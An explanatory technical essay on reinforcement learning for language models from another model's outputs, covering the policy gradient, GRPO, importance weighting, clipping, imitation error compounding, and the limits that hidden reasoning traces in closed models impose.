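# Reinforcement learning from another model's outputs: why mismatch between a model and its training data limits learning

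## How a language model learns from attempts, and what changes when another model made them

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and updating its parameters to make high-scoring attempts more probable and low-scoring ones less so. Developers rely on it for mathematics, programming and work with software tools, where a program can often check the result. In the standard form, the model being trained generates the attempts. Developers can usually also get text generated by a stronger model, but text from the leading commercial models contains answers without the reasoning that led to them. Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from another model's text, and by what method.

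### Probabilities, trajectories and rewards

A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). Software picks a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, until the attempt ends. Researchers call this rule for assigning probabilities a policy and write it as π. The learner is the model in training. The sampler is the model that generated the training data. It may be the learner itself, an older copy of the learner or a different model. A teacher is a model other than the learner, usually a stronger one, whose text or judgements help train the learner.

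Everything a model generates in one attempt is a trajectory. In a reasoning model it has two parts: a reasoning trace, in which the model works towards an answer, and an output, which is the part a user sees. Write x for the prompt and y for the trajectory, with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. Each token depends on those before it, so the probability of the whole trajectory is a product:

π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × π(y₃|x, y₁, y₂) × …

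A trajectory of three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has probability 0.36, the product of the three. Real trajectories run to thousands of tokens, so small differences between two models' token probabilities multiply into large ones. If one model assigns each token of a thousand-token text 1.01 times the probability that another model does, it assigns the whole text about 21,000 times the probability.

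Finally, learning requires a reward, a number R(y) that scores the whole attempt. For arithmetic, the reward can be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### The policy gradient

Suppose the prompt is 27 + 3 × 6, and the learner makes four attempts. Two multiply first and get 45, the correct answer. The third adds first and gets 180. The fourth multiplies first but miscalculates 3 × 6 as 16 and gets 43. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and their average, 0.5, is the baseline. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the baseline, so the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5.

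The update to the learner then follows the policy gradient:

E[ A(y) ∇log π(y|x) ]

The term ∇log π(y|x) is the direction in the model's parameter space that raises the log-probability of attempt y fastest. A(y) is the advantage, and Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a positive advantage makes the attempt more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. E is the average over attempts, in practice over a handful of them. Here, that average is half the sum of the two right attempts' directions minus half the sum of the two wrong attempts' directions, all divided by four.

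In the simplest versions, every token of an attempt shares the attempt's advantage. The attempt that ended at 43 was right to multiply first, but its negative advantage pushes that decision down along with the slip. The other attempts in the group can offset this. If all the attempts open with the same words, the decision to multiply first gets +0.5 twice and −0.5 once, a net push upwards, while the decision to add first gets −0.5. The comparison works because the learner produced several near variants of one solution, some of which failed. The learner still gets little information from each attempt. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a research post by an AI company, describes it as a fixed number of bits per attempt, however many tokens the attempt contains.

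The attempts must come from the learner because the gradient of its expected reward is an average over its own attempts. The expected reward, which training tries to maximise, is the sum of π(y|x) R(y) over all possible trajectories y, where π(y|x) is the learner's probability of producing y given x. Its gradient is the sum of R(y) ∇π(y|x), and since ∇π = π ∇log π, this equals the sum of π(y|x) R(y) ∇log π(y|x). Sampling from the learner weights each trajectory by π(y|x), so averaging R(y) ∇log π(y|x) over the samples estimates this sum. If the attempts come from another model, they are weighted by that model's probabilities instead, and the average is no longer an estimate of the gradient of the learner's expected reward.

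The baseline depends on the same fact. Subtracting a constant b from every reward leaves the expected update unchanged only because the sum of π(y|x) ∇log π(y|x) is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the sum is zero. When a different model samples the attempts, the corresponding term is not zero. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) builds on work by Marek and Ryabinin to show that, at any given point in a text, this leftover term equals the average advantage there times a step that reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) from the sampler to the learner. Where attempts tend to go well, the update therefore pulls the learner towards the sampler's general behaviour, whether or not that behaviour contributed to the success, and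 where attempts tend to go badly, it pushes the learner away from it.

Most of the experiments on this subject use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO samples a group of attempts at each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This turns the four advantages above into +1, +1, −1 and −1. GRPO also uses a rule called clipping, which limits how much the learner can gain by moving away from the copy that generated the group.

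Dividing by the standard deviation makes a rare success count for more. With the formula for right-or-wrong rewards in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), a single success among four attempts gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If every attempt in a group succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

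### Imitation as the alternative

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), a developer trains the learner to predict a finished text token by token, without attempts or scores. *DeepSeekMath* writes SFT and GRPO as one formula, a coefficient times ∇log π. In GRPO, the learner writes the text, and the coefficient comes from the advantage, so it can be negative. In SFT, the text comes from a fixed dataset and the coefficient is always 1. SFT on a worked solution to 27 + 3 × 6 raises the probability of every token in it, including both the reasoning and the phrasing.

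SFT requires good examples of all the text that the learner should later produce, including the reasoning if the learner is to reason. It doesn't use wrong attempts or the sampler's probabilities. Reinforcement learning can work without an example solution, but it requires a way to score attempts, attempts that differ in score, and a sampler that is the learner or close to it.

Data is on-policy if the learner's current version generated it, and off-policy otherwise. The usual objection to off-policy imitation, as Thinking Machines describe it, is that the learner practises in situations the teacher gets into rather than those it will get into itself. For example, a teacher that never makes sign errors never demonstrates how to recover from one, so the learner, which will make some, drifts further from anything it saw in training. They compare this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster,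 who plays superb moves in positions that a novice rarely reaches.

An experiment in *DeepSeekMath* suggests that the origin of the text matters even when all of it is correct. The researchers trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters to imitate only its own successful solutions. One version used solutions from the model as it was before this training, and the other used solutions from the current model at each point in training. The two scored about the same early on, when the model had hardly changed, but later the version with fresh solutions scored clearly higher on both test sets. GRPO did better still, which DeepSeek's researchers attribute to its ability to vary the coefficient and to penalise wrong answers.

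### The scale of mismatch

Off-policy attempts can come from a copy of the learner that differs only by rounding errors, from a rival company's model, or from anything in between.

| Sampler | Reasoning trace | Sampler's token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The learner's own weights, run in different software | complete | recorded |
| A copy of the learner a few updates old | complete | recorded |
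| A copy of the learner hundreds of updates old | complete | recorded |
| A different model with visible reasoning | complete | computable if its weights are public |
| A different model with hidden reasoning | a summary or nothing | missing for the trace |

The smallest mismatch arises even without a second model. Developers generate attempts with an inference engine tuned for speed, such as vLLM, and compute the updates with a different program. Both programs load the same weights, but they add numbers in different orders, which affects the totals because computers round the result of each addition. Nominally on-policy attempts are therefore slightly off-policy, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes.

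Even a small average gap between the probabilities computed by the inference engine and the training program can matter. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, in a sentence that began "The problem states that". Most tokens matched closely, but at the word "that", the training program's first choice was a colon and a line break. In the training of a smaller model, the average gap was small, but the worst tokens differed by about 1.0 in log-probability, or a factor of 2.7 in probability. The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B-A3B twice, once with the inference engine vLLM and once with an engine they built to match the trainer's probabilities bit for bit. The reward on held-out competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067 after step 280 with vLLM, but climbed to 0.534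 with the exact engine.

A smaller check in the same work shows the policy gradient moving some token probabilities in the wrong direction. In the first ten training steps, 17.3% of tokens with vLLM, and none with the exact engine, moved against the sign of their advantage, becoming less probable after a success or more probable after a failure.

This damage seems repairable, at least in short runs. Li and colleagues trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles for 40 steps, running the sampler in 8-bit arithmetic to widen the gap. A correction raised accuracy from 26.4% to 46.5%, the same as in their on-policy runs.

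Mismatch also arises when attempts come from an older copy of the learner. Developers accept this mismatch because it speeds up training. Some attempts take far longer to generate than others, and a training system that waits for the slowest leaves chips idle. Running generation and training at the same time has made training up to three times as fast, according to *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), but the learner then trains on attempts by a copy that is some updates behind. In the paper's experiments, a model of 7 billion parameters collapsed on competition mathematics when it trained on attempts from a copy ten updates old, even with capped importance weights (the learner's probability of a text divided by the sampler's, a standard correction). On a longer task with tools, the same correction failed at a lag of only two updates.

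Li and colleagues also tested a sampler that stayed frozen for all 40 steps. Their small model started at 8.2% accuracy. On-policy training raised it to 46.5%, while the plain policy gradient on stale attempts lowered it to 0.2%. With the best correction, it reached 32.0%. They explain that staleness does more harm than rounding because the rounding gap stays about the same size throughout training, whereas the lag grows with every update, and the errors it causes go into the next update and increase the lag further.

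The number of updates separating a copy from the learner is only a rough measure of how much they differ. Ten large updates may change the learner more than a hundred small ones, and Li and colleagues cite work by Song and colleagues in which collapse depended on the lag multiplied by the learning rate. The effect of lag also depends on the training method. In *LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL*, Ritter, Oertell and colleagues (2026) trained with copies more than 400 updates old, using an objective designed for stale data. They matched the performance of a published coding model with about a third as many generated attempts, and they conclude that on-policy data is not necessary for this kind of training.

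Each of these samplers is the current learner or a recent version of it. Their trajectories resemble the learner's own and contain the same kinds of mistakes. The developer can also record every token and its probability.

A different model has learned from other training data, and it phrases things and splits up problems differently. Much of its text may be far off-policy, meaning that the learner would almost never produce it. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) still works on this text when the reasoning is visible. Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts with full responses, including reasoning, from the open model QwQ-32B, and reached 60% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. The score rose quickly at first and then more slowly, and Thinking Machines estimates by extrapolation that reaching 70% would take about two million prompts. If the teacher is an open model, a developer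 can also run it on any text, including the learner's own attempts, and read the probability it gives to each token.

### What closed models show, and what is missing

The makers of closed models allow much less. Anthropic's *Thinking*, its guide for developers, describes the hidden part of a response as the place where its model Claude restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that do not hold up. Depending on the setting, a developer receives either a summary written by a separate model or an empty field, which is the default on recent models. The full reasoning is returned only as an encrypted block, which the developer can send back for the next turn but cannot read. Anthropic cites preventing misuse as a reason, and warns that some models may refuse a request to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

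OpenAI's developer interface similarly counts and charges for reasoning tokens, which can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands per response, but does not return them. Developers can request a summary instead. The official reference lists the settings as "auto", "concise" and "detailed", according to a reply to JD42 in the OpenAI forum thread *'concise' reasoning summary returns null since March 27*.

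Someone who wants to train on such data therefore lacks the reasoning trace. This matters little for a problem like 27 + 3 × 6. But for a hard proof, the output may be a page of clean argument, while the trace is twenty pages of false starts that led the model to the proof.

The sampler's token probabilities are also missing. Even if a company published them for an answer, they would be conditional on the hidden trace that came before it. The overall probability of the answer is the sum, over every trace the model might have written, of the probability of the trace times the probability of the answer given that trace. Nobody outside the company can calculate that sum, so nobody outside can compute the exact importance weight that would correct for the data having come from another model.

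Finally, the data contains no attempt by the learner. If a strong teacher answers the sum four times, it will write 45 each time, so every reward will be 1 and every advantage will be zero. GRPO then provides no training signal, because none of the answers shows this learner's tendency to add before it multiplies. A dataset from an open teacher has the same defect, but the teacher's probabilities can be used to score attempts the learner makes later. With a closed teacher, the developer can still have the learner try the same prompts, but must find another way to score the results.

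Researchers disagree about whether a learner can reinforce a closed model's outputs or only imitate them. Ritter and colleagues have shown that learning can still work when the sampler lags far behind the learner, but their sampler was an earlier state of the learner, and they had its probability for every attempt. Researchers also disagree about how much the learner loses when the teacher's reasoning traces are hidden. The loss is small if a good output already contains what is worth learning, or if a model can write a plausible trace backwards from the answer, but large if the skill lies in the checking and the abandoned paths. A developer who has only another model's outputs can use them to build an evaluator that scores the learner's own attempts. The evaluator could be a simple answer checker or a second model that compares each attempt with the teacher's answer. This would put the learner's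 attempts back into the training data, but whether it can also make up for the missing reasoning is unsettled.

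## Why another model's trajectories may give little to reinforce

Reinforcement learning makes a learner do more of some things it already does, and less of others. Another model's text may contain little that the learner would write. If the developer corrects for this mismatch, most updates shrink to almost nothing. If the developer ignores it, the training becomes a kind of imitation. This is the main argument that mismatch itself limits learning, and it applies even when the other model's reasoning is visible and every score is right.

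### The importance weight

The on-policy gradient is the sum of π(y|x) A(y) ∇log π(y|x) over all trajectories y. Call the sampler's policy μ. Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y|x) turns the sum into an average over the sampler's text:

E_{y∼μ}[ w(y) A(y) ∇log π(y|x) ], where w(y) = π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

The factor w(y), the importance weight, is the learner's probability of writing an attempt divided by the sampler's, so an attempt the learner would write twice as often as the sampler counts double. The weighted average equals the on-policy gradient exactly, as long as the sampler has some chance of producing every attempt the learner could produce. With these weights, subtracting a constant baseline again leaves the average unchanged.

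Both probabilities are products over tokens, so the weight is a product of token ratios:

w(y) = π(y₁|x)/μ(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁)/μ(y₂|x, y₁) × …

For a 1,000-token text from the sampler, an average log token ratio of −0.001 gives a total of −1 and a weight of e⁻¹, or about 0.37. An average of −0.05 gives a total of −50 and a weight of about 2 × 10⁻²², even though the learner typically gives a token about 95% of the probability that the sampler gives it.

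The weights average exactly 1 over everything the sampler might write, because the sum of μ(y|x) × π(y|x)/μ(y|x) is the learner's total probability. So if nearly all the weights are around 10⁻²², a few must be enormous to bring the average up to 1. These belong to texts that the learner writes often but the sampler almost never writes, so a dataset of any practical size won't contain them. The weighted gradient is therefore close to zero for almost every actual dataset, even though its average over all possible datasets is correct.

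A formula in *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) shows how fast this gets worse with length. If the token ratios are independent and each has a variance of 0.01, the weight of a text has a variance of 1.7 at 100 tokens and about 21,000 at 1,000 tokens.

### How many attempts a correction needs

Statisticians measure the damage with the effective sample size, which for B attempts with weights w₁ to w_B is:

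(w₁ + … + w_B)² / (w₁² + … + w_B²)

The effective sample size of 64 equally weighted attempts is 64. If one attempt has a weight of 1 and the other 63 have weights of 0.001, the effective sample size is about 1.1, and the update is roughly as noisy as one computed from a single attempt.

Huang and colleagues tracked the effective sample size in the run that collapsed on attempts ten updates old. It fell first, and then the learner diverged sharply from the sampler and its reward and test accuracy dropped. Their remedy multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the ratio of the effective sample size to its on-policy value, and adds a baseline chosen to minimise variance. With this remedy, training stayed stable on attempts up to 128 updates old. On a long task with tools, it matched the best accuracy of on-policy training in about 42 hours instead of 105. For stale copies, variance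 seems to be the main problem, and developers can manage it. But the remedy takes smaller steps when the weights are uneven, and with a very different sampler the steps could become too small to teach the learner much.

Effective sample size can also mislead because it depends only on the texts in the sample. If all 64 weights were roughly equal and near 10⁻²², it would be close to 64, even though the learner would write none of those texts. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, warn that variances estimated from the sample can be unreliable in a similar way. They prove instead that, in fairly general conditions, an accurate estimate takes about exp(D) samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the sampler from the learner, which is the average of log(π/μ) over text that the learner writes. The 1,000-token example used an average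 over the sampler's text, which gives the divergence in the other direction. The two divergences can differ a good deal, so a weight of 10⁻²² does not translate directly into a number of samples.

Coin tosses show how quickly the number of samples needed grows with sequence length. Suppose the sampler tosses a fair coin and the learner tosses one that lands heads 60% of the time. By Chatterjee and Diaconis's formula, a developer who wants to estimate something about the learner's sequences from the sampler's needs about 7.5 samples for sequences of 100 tosses. For 1,000 tosses, the developer needs about 560 million, give or take a factor of several hundred. A calculation based on variance overstates the difficulty, giving about 10¹⁷, but even 560 million attempts at one prompt is impractical. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points out that one can satisfy such a condition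 either by using more samples or by bringing the two distributions closer together. For sequences of 1,000 tosses, only the second is practical.

The theorem still allows a strong sampler to help in one case. Its lower limit is a worst case, and Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a separate version for rare events, such as success on a problem that the learner almost always fails. The relevant divergence is then from the learner's successful attempts alone to the sampler. (*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) settles the borderline sample sizes that this version left undecided.) A sampler that often succeeds can therefore give a better estimate than the learner's own attempts, but only if its successes look like the learner's rare ones. A teacher that solves the problem by another route, or in another style, doesn't meet that condition.

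With enough samples, the weighted update equals the on-policy update, so even with a perfect estimate, the learner learns only what it would have learnt from its own attempts. If it solves a problem once in a million tries, successful attempts contribute about a millionth of the gradient, even when another model wrote them.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*, found that the correction cancelled the other sampler's effect. They drew extra training samples from a version of the learner set to a higher temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common. These samples kept the learner's choices varied during training, but the variety collapsed when the researchers weighted the same kind of samples back to the ordinary policy. Ordinary samples preserved the variety when weighted as if they had come from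 the high-temperature version. The experiment measured variety rather than accuracy, and its two samplers were the same model at different temperatures, but a correction that works should cancel the effect of any sampler.

### Token ratios and clipping

Most developers avoid the full product. GRPO multiplies each token's part of the update by that token's own ratio and leaves out the ratios of earlier tokens. This keeps the numbers manageable, but as Zhang and colleagues show, the update no longer estimates the on-policy gradient, because nothing corrects for how likely the learner was to reach that point in the text. The ratio adjusts the choice of one token to the learner's probabilities, but the sampler wrote everything before and after it. The update therefore improves the learner's choice of a single token within another model's text. A poor choice can earn a good score because a strong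 sampler recovered from it, even if the learner would not have.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* that the error from this shortcut is at most proportional to e^D − 1, where D here is the sum of the absolute log ratios of all the tokens. This factor is at least 1.7 in the milder 1,000-token example, where D is at least 1, and at least 5 × 10²¹ in the other, where D is at least 50. The actual error could still be small, but an upper bound that large can't guarantee that the update points in a useful direction.

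As a compromise, Zhang and colleagues multiply only the ratios up to the current token. This product varies less than the full one, and the correction is still exact if each token's advantage depends only on the text so far. In their experiments, though, every token gets the score of the whole attempt, which also depends on what the sampler wrote after that token. With older copies of the learner as samplers, their method had the best average score on competition mathematics for models of 4 and 14 billion parameters. If the sampler were a very different model, the correction for the last tokens of a long text would still include almost the full product.

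Token ratios also shrink the update for any step that the learner is much less likely to take than the sampler, which matters most when the sampler is a better model. Suppose a correct solution contains a step to which the sampler gives a probability of 0.5 and the learner 0.001. The ratio is 0.002, so the step gets 0.2% of the update it would get if the two models agreed. A step to which both models give 0.5 gets the full update, though the learner hardly needs it. The steps least familiar to the learner are often the ones worth learning from a stronger model, and they are reinforced least. The weighting is meant to match on-policy training, in which the learner would take the unfamiliar step once in a thousand tries and the step would be reinforced about that often.

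Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO adapts, also clips the ratio. It multiplies the advantage by the ratio, and separately by the ratio held between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, then maximises the smaller product. Here ε is a small number such as 0.2. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) explains that this removes the incentive to push the ratio outside that range. Every ratio starts near 1 when a recent copy of the learner wrote the attempts, but many start far outside the range when another model wrote them. The effect of clipping on those tokens depends on whether the attempt succeeded.

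| | Learner finds the token much less likely than the sampler does | Learner finds the token much more likely |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt scored above the baseline | update stays, but the small ratio shrinks it | no update |
| Attempt scored below the baseline | no update | update stays, and the large ratio enlarges it |

In a successful attempt, clipping does not affect the token with the ratio of 0.002, but its update is tiny because the ratio is so small. In a failed attempt, clipping removes the penalty on that token.

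Yan, Li and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in training in *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance*. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, groups of eight solutions per problem: seven of its own and one by DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model with visible reasoning. They set R1's probability to 1 for every token instead of calculating it, partly because the two models split text into different tokens. The ratio was then the learner's own probability of the token, which is not a true importance weight but has the same bias against unfamiliar steps. Training quickly reinforced the parts of R1's solutions to which the learner already assigned high probability, but not the others. The learner's attempts became less varied, and its early lead over on-policy training disappeared.

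Yan and colleagues then replaced the ratio r with r/(r + 0.1). This raises the multiplier on the update from 0.001 to about 0.01 for a token to which the learner assigns probability 0.001, and lowers it from 0.5 to about 0.14 for a token at 0.5. The more familiar token still has the larger multiplier, but by a factor of about 14 instead of 500. The method, called LUFFY, averaged 50.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5% for on-policy training, 44.1% for SFT on the same R1 solutions, and 48.2% for SFT followed by reinforcement learning. On a set of hard problems, the rewards of Llama-3.1-8B fell to zero with on-policy training, because it almost never succeeded, but rose steadily with LUFFY.

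Performance improved when the unfamiliar tokens counted for more, which supports the diagnosis. The results also weaken the sceptics' conclusion, since R1's solutions contained something worth learning and much of the shortfall came from how the standard formula weighted them. But the learner had R1's complete reasoning to learn from, and it generated seven of the eight solutions in each group itself.

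Weights on whole sequences have a similar bias against long attempts. The logarithms of the ratios add up over the sequence, so a long correct solution is more likely to get a very low weight than a short one. *ReSPO* (2026) calls this gradient starvation. The bias matters for reasoning models because successful attempts at harder problems tend to be longer. *ReSPO* reshapes the sequence weights to counter it, and on a 30-billion-parameter model it had an early lead over the strongest rival method of 4.2 percentage points in one setting and 5.4 in another.

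### Training without the weights

A developer can also omit the importance weights and train on A(y) ∇log π(y|x) directly. For attempts that scored above the baseline, this is SFT with higher-scoring attempts weighted more heavily. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no baseline, a learner with enough capacity and data learns to reproduce the sampler's distribution over successful attempts. It learns how the sampler solves problems, including its phrasing, but the update doesn't depend on which of the learner's own approaches work.

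This is imitation, which may be just what a developer wants from a stronger model, but it has limits. One is that the learner has no failed attempt of its own to compare with the success, whereas it did in the four attempts at 27 + 3 × 6.

Penalizing another model's failed attempts can correct an error that the learner hardly ever makes while strengthening one that it makes often. Suppose that the learner wrongly adds first with probability 0.9, correctly multiplies first with probability 0.099 and rounds 27 to 30 with probability 0.001. The other model rounded and failed. A penalty on rounding lowers the logit for rounding (the raw score that the learner converts into a probability) and raises the logits of the other options in proportion to their current probabilities. The logit for adding first therefore rises about nine times as much as the logit for multiplying first, which makes the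 learner even more likely to choose the mistake over the correct step.

In on-policy training, such a push fades by itself, because once the learner stops rounding, it produces no more rounded attempts to penalise. A fixed dataset contains the same failure at every pass, and a log-probability has no lower limit, so training keeps pushing the failure's probability down. This is one way unweighted training can become unstable. In the arithmetic experiment by Li, Zhou and Lan, the plain policy gradient on a frozen sampler's attempts removed nearly all of the model's already low starting accuracy.

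Some developers therefore discard failed attempts that are too far from what the learner would produce. According to Huang and colleagues, the training of DeepSeek-V3.2 dropped attempts that had a negative advantage and whose average token ratio showed too large a mismatch. This rule assumes that off-policy successes are safe to keep, and *CARM* (2026) tested that assumption on Qwen3.5-9B. With the same mismatch measure and threshold, dropping only mismatched failures gave 60.3% on three years of AIME problems, while dropping mismatched successes as well gave 75.6%. On a programming benchmark, dropping both raised the score from 42.2% to 50.6%. A correct answer evidently didn't guarantee a useful update, but the attempts came from older versions of the same model, so the test doesn't show that a teacher's successes would do harm.

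Two newer training objectives, TOPR and OAPL, try to avoid the choice between vanishing weights and plain imitation.

### Errors that compound

Imitation is especially difficult on long tasks, a problem that robotics researchers analysed well before language models could reason. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) considers a learner that copies an expert over T steps. The learner makes a mistake with probability ε per step in situations the expert encounters. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, it would make about Tε of them. But one mistake may put it in a situation the expert never encountered, where its training gives no guidance, and it may then err at every remaining step. The total can be as high as T²ε, and for some tasks it does grow that fast.

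Ross and colleagues use an example from earlier work by Kääriäinen in which the expected number of mistakes can be calculated exactly. A model predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training, the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the model's own prediction. With an error rate of 1 in 10,000 and a sequence of 1,000 items, the model makes an average of 0.1 mistakes when given correct inputs and about 47 when given its own predictions.

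This is the mathematical form of the chess problem in Thinking Machines' post, and it applies to reinforcement learning on another model's text as well as to SFT. Unweighted updates and updates weighted by token-level ratios both train the learner in contexts that the sampler wrote.

Ross and colleagues propose a method called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert states what it would have done in each situation the learner reached, and the learner trains on all the answers collected so far. After enough rounds, the extra loss is about uTε instead of T²ε, where ε is now the error rate in the learner's own situations and u is the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only linearly with the length T. If some mistakes can't be repaired, u can be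 as large as T and the advantage disappears. DAgger also requires an expert that will respond to the learner's own unfinished attempts, so a fixed dataset of another model's answers isn't enough.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the danger of long tasks is smaller than this analysis suggests. They study the loss that SFT uses, the negative log-probability of the demonstrated text, instead of a count of wrong steps. For an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the learner falls short of the expert's expected reward by at most

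8R × log(2|Π|/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward possible, n is the number of demonstrations, and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could end up with. The length of the task does not appear in the formula. For an attempt that scores 1 or 0 at the end, R is 1 whether the attempt takes a hundred steps or ten thousand.

The proof works with whole attempts. Until the learner first departs from the expert, both are in the same situations, so the chance of ever departing is the same whether one follows the expert's path or the learner's. Everything after the first departure can lower the learner's reward by at most R. The learner therefore does well if its chance of ever departing is small, and training on the log-probability of complete demonstrations reduces that chance at a rate that does not depend on length. Foster and colleagues also prove that no method that queries the expert,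 including DAgger, can do better in general without further assumptions about the policies. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall didn't grow with the length of the task. In small text-generation experiments, the shortfall was also largely independent of length, though less clearly.

Language models only partly meet the conditions for the guarantee. The learner must use the same parameters at every step, as language models do. The total reward must not grow with length, which holds when a checker scores the final answer. The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy exactly, and a small model copying a much larger one probably can't. Foster and colleagues extend their results to learners that can't represent the policy exactly, but leave a full study to others.

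A language model also picks its tokens at random, and for random experts the shortfall shrinks only with the square root of n, so halving it can take four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. The slowly shrinking term in that bound depends on how much the expert's own score varies, so it is small for a teacher that nearly always succeeds. The disagreement with Ross and colleagues is therefore more about the learner's capacity than the length of the task. Enough complete demonstrations will bring the learner close to the teacher, however long the task, provided it could in principle reproduce the teacher's behavior. Otherwise, it will keep making mistakes that the teacher's text never shows it how to repair.

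### When the reasoning is hidden

So far the developer could at least read the whole trajectory. A closed model shows only the output o, whose probability is a sum over every trace z that could have come before it:

μ(o|x) = Σ_z μ(z|x) μ(o|x, z)

Suppose a teacher always answers 45 to 27 + 3 × 6. It multiplies first in half of its hidden traces and factorises the sum as 3 × (9 + 6) in the other half. The learner multiplies first with probability 0.5, factorises with probability 0.001 and otherwise adds first and gets 180. The weight of an attempt is the learner's probability of using that method divided by the teacher's, so it is 0.5/0.5 = 1 if the teacher multiplied first and 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 if it factorised. Because the output is 45 in both cases, we can't tell from it which weight is right.

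The developer could try to weight the output alone. The learner reaches 45 with probability 0.501 and the teacher with probability 1, so the weight is 0.501, the average of the weights for the two traces. Because of this averaging, weights on outputs would vary less than weights on whole trajectories, if anyone could calculate them. But an output's probability is a sum over every trace that could lead to it, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ different traces of 1,000 tokens. Even the company that runs the model could only estimate the sum, by sampling traces. An outsider can estimate the probability of an answer as short as 45 by asking the question many times and counting. But a long proof or program will hardly ever recur word for word, and a single copy is compatible with any probability above zero, so its exact weight can't be calculated from the output alone, even in principle.

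Knowing the weight would not be enough in any case, because the update also requires the direction that makes the output more likely, and for a learner that reasons before it answers this is an average over traces:

∇log π(o|x) = Σ_z π(z|x, o) ∇log π(z, o|x)

The factor π(z|x, o) is the probability that the learner used trace z, given that it arrived at output o. The sum includes only the learner's own traces that lead to o. Such traces are easy to get for 27 + 3 × 6, since half of the learner's attempts end at 45, but the learner has none for a proof it has never found.

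The developer can still run SFT on the output without a reasoning trace. But this teaches the learner to write the finished proof immediately after the question, whereas the teacher reasoned first. The guarantee of Foster and colleagues may not apply here, because it assumes that the learner can represent the policy it copies. A learner that could match the teacher when it reasons first may be unable to produce the same proofs without that reasoning.

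## Why off-policy data may still be usable with a different training objective

Text from a very different model is a poor basis for estimating the policy gradient, but developers do not have to estimate it. They might also get a model that scores well by using another objective, one whose updates can be computed from text by any author. On this view, the data is usable and the problem is the loss, the quantity that training reduces. The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which training on the same dataset ruins a model with one loss and improves it with another.

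### Limiting the penalty on failures

In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) compared training objectives on a fixed dataset. They had Llama 3 8B, an open model, write 16 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Each solution scored +1 if its answer was right and −1 if it was wrong. They then trained the same model in one pass over these solutions, so the data came from the model as it was before training and included all its reasoning. With REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient without importance weights, accuracy rose at first, but by the end most of the model's answers were malformed. PPO made little progress because most solutions soon fell outside its clipping range. With their own method, TOPR, the model kept improving.

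REINFORCE fails here because nothing limits how far it pushes down the failures in a fixed dataset. TOPR changes only the update for failures:

success: R(y) ∇log π(y|x)

failure: min(π(y|x)/μ(y|x), 1) × R(y) ∇log π(y|x)

A success gets the same update as in SFT, however unlikely the learner is to produce it. If the learner starts as a copy of the sampler, the weight on a failure starts at 1 and shrinks as the learner becomes less likely to produce that failure. Once the learner writes a failed solution a tenth as often as the sampler did, the penalty is a tenth as strong. The weight is capped at 1 so that one very large weight can't dominate an update. Le Roux and colleagues prove that this objective has an upper limit, and that it would have none if the weight on failures had any minimum above zero.

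Dropping the failures also kept training stable, but final accuracy was substantially lower. The failures helped most on problems that the model rarely or never solved. Accuracy peaked when successes made up only 10–20% of the total weight. A developer can reach that share by choosing the data or by moving the baseline. If half the attempts succeeded, a baseline of 0.6 turns rewards of +1 and −1 into +0.4 and −1.6, so successes carry 20% of the weight.

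In another experiment, the larger Llama 3 70B wrote 16 solutions to each training problem in MATH, a harder collection, apparently along with four written checks of each solution. The 8B model learned from these 480,000 examples, in which the reasoning was again visible, to judge whether a solution is right. Its accuracy as a judge rose from 32.6% to 70.9%, partly because better formatting cut unreadable verdicts from 34.2% to 0.9%. Le Roux and colleagues compared this judge only with the untrained model, so the result doesn't show whether TOPR taught it more than SFT would have.
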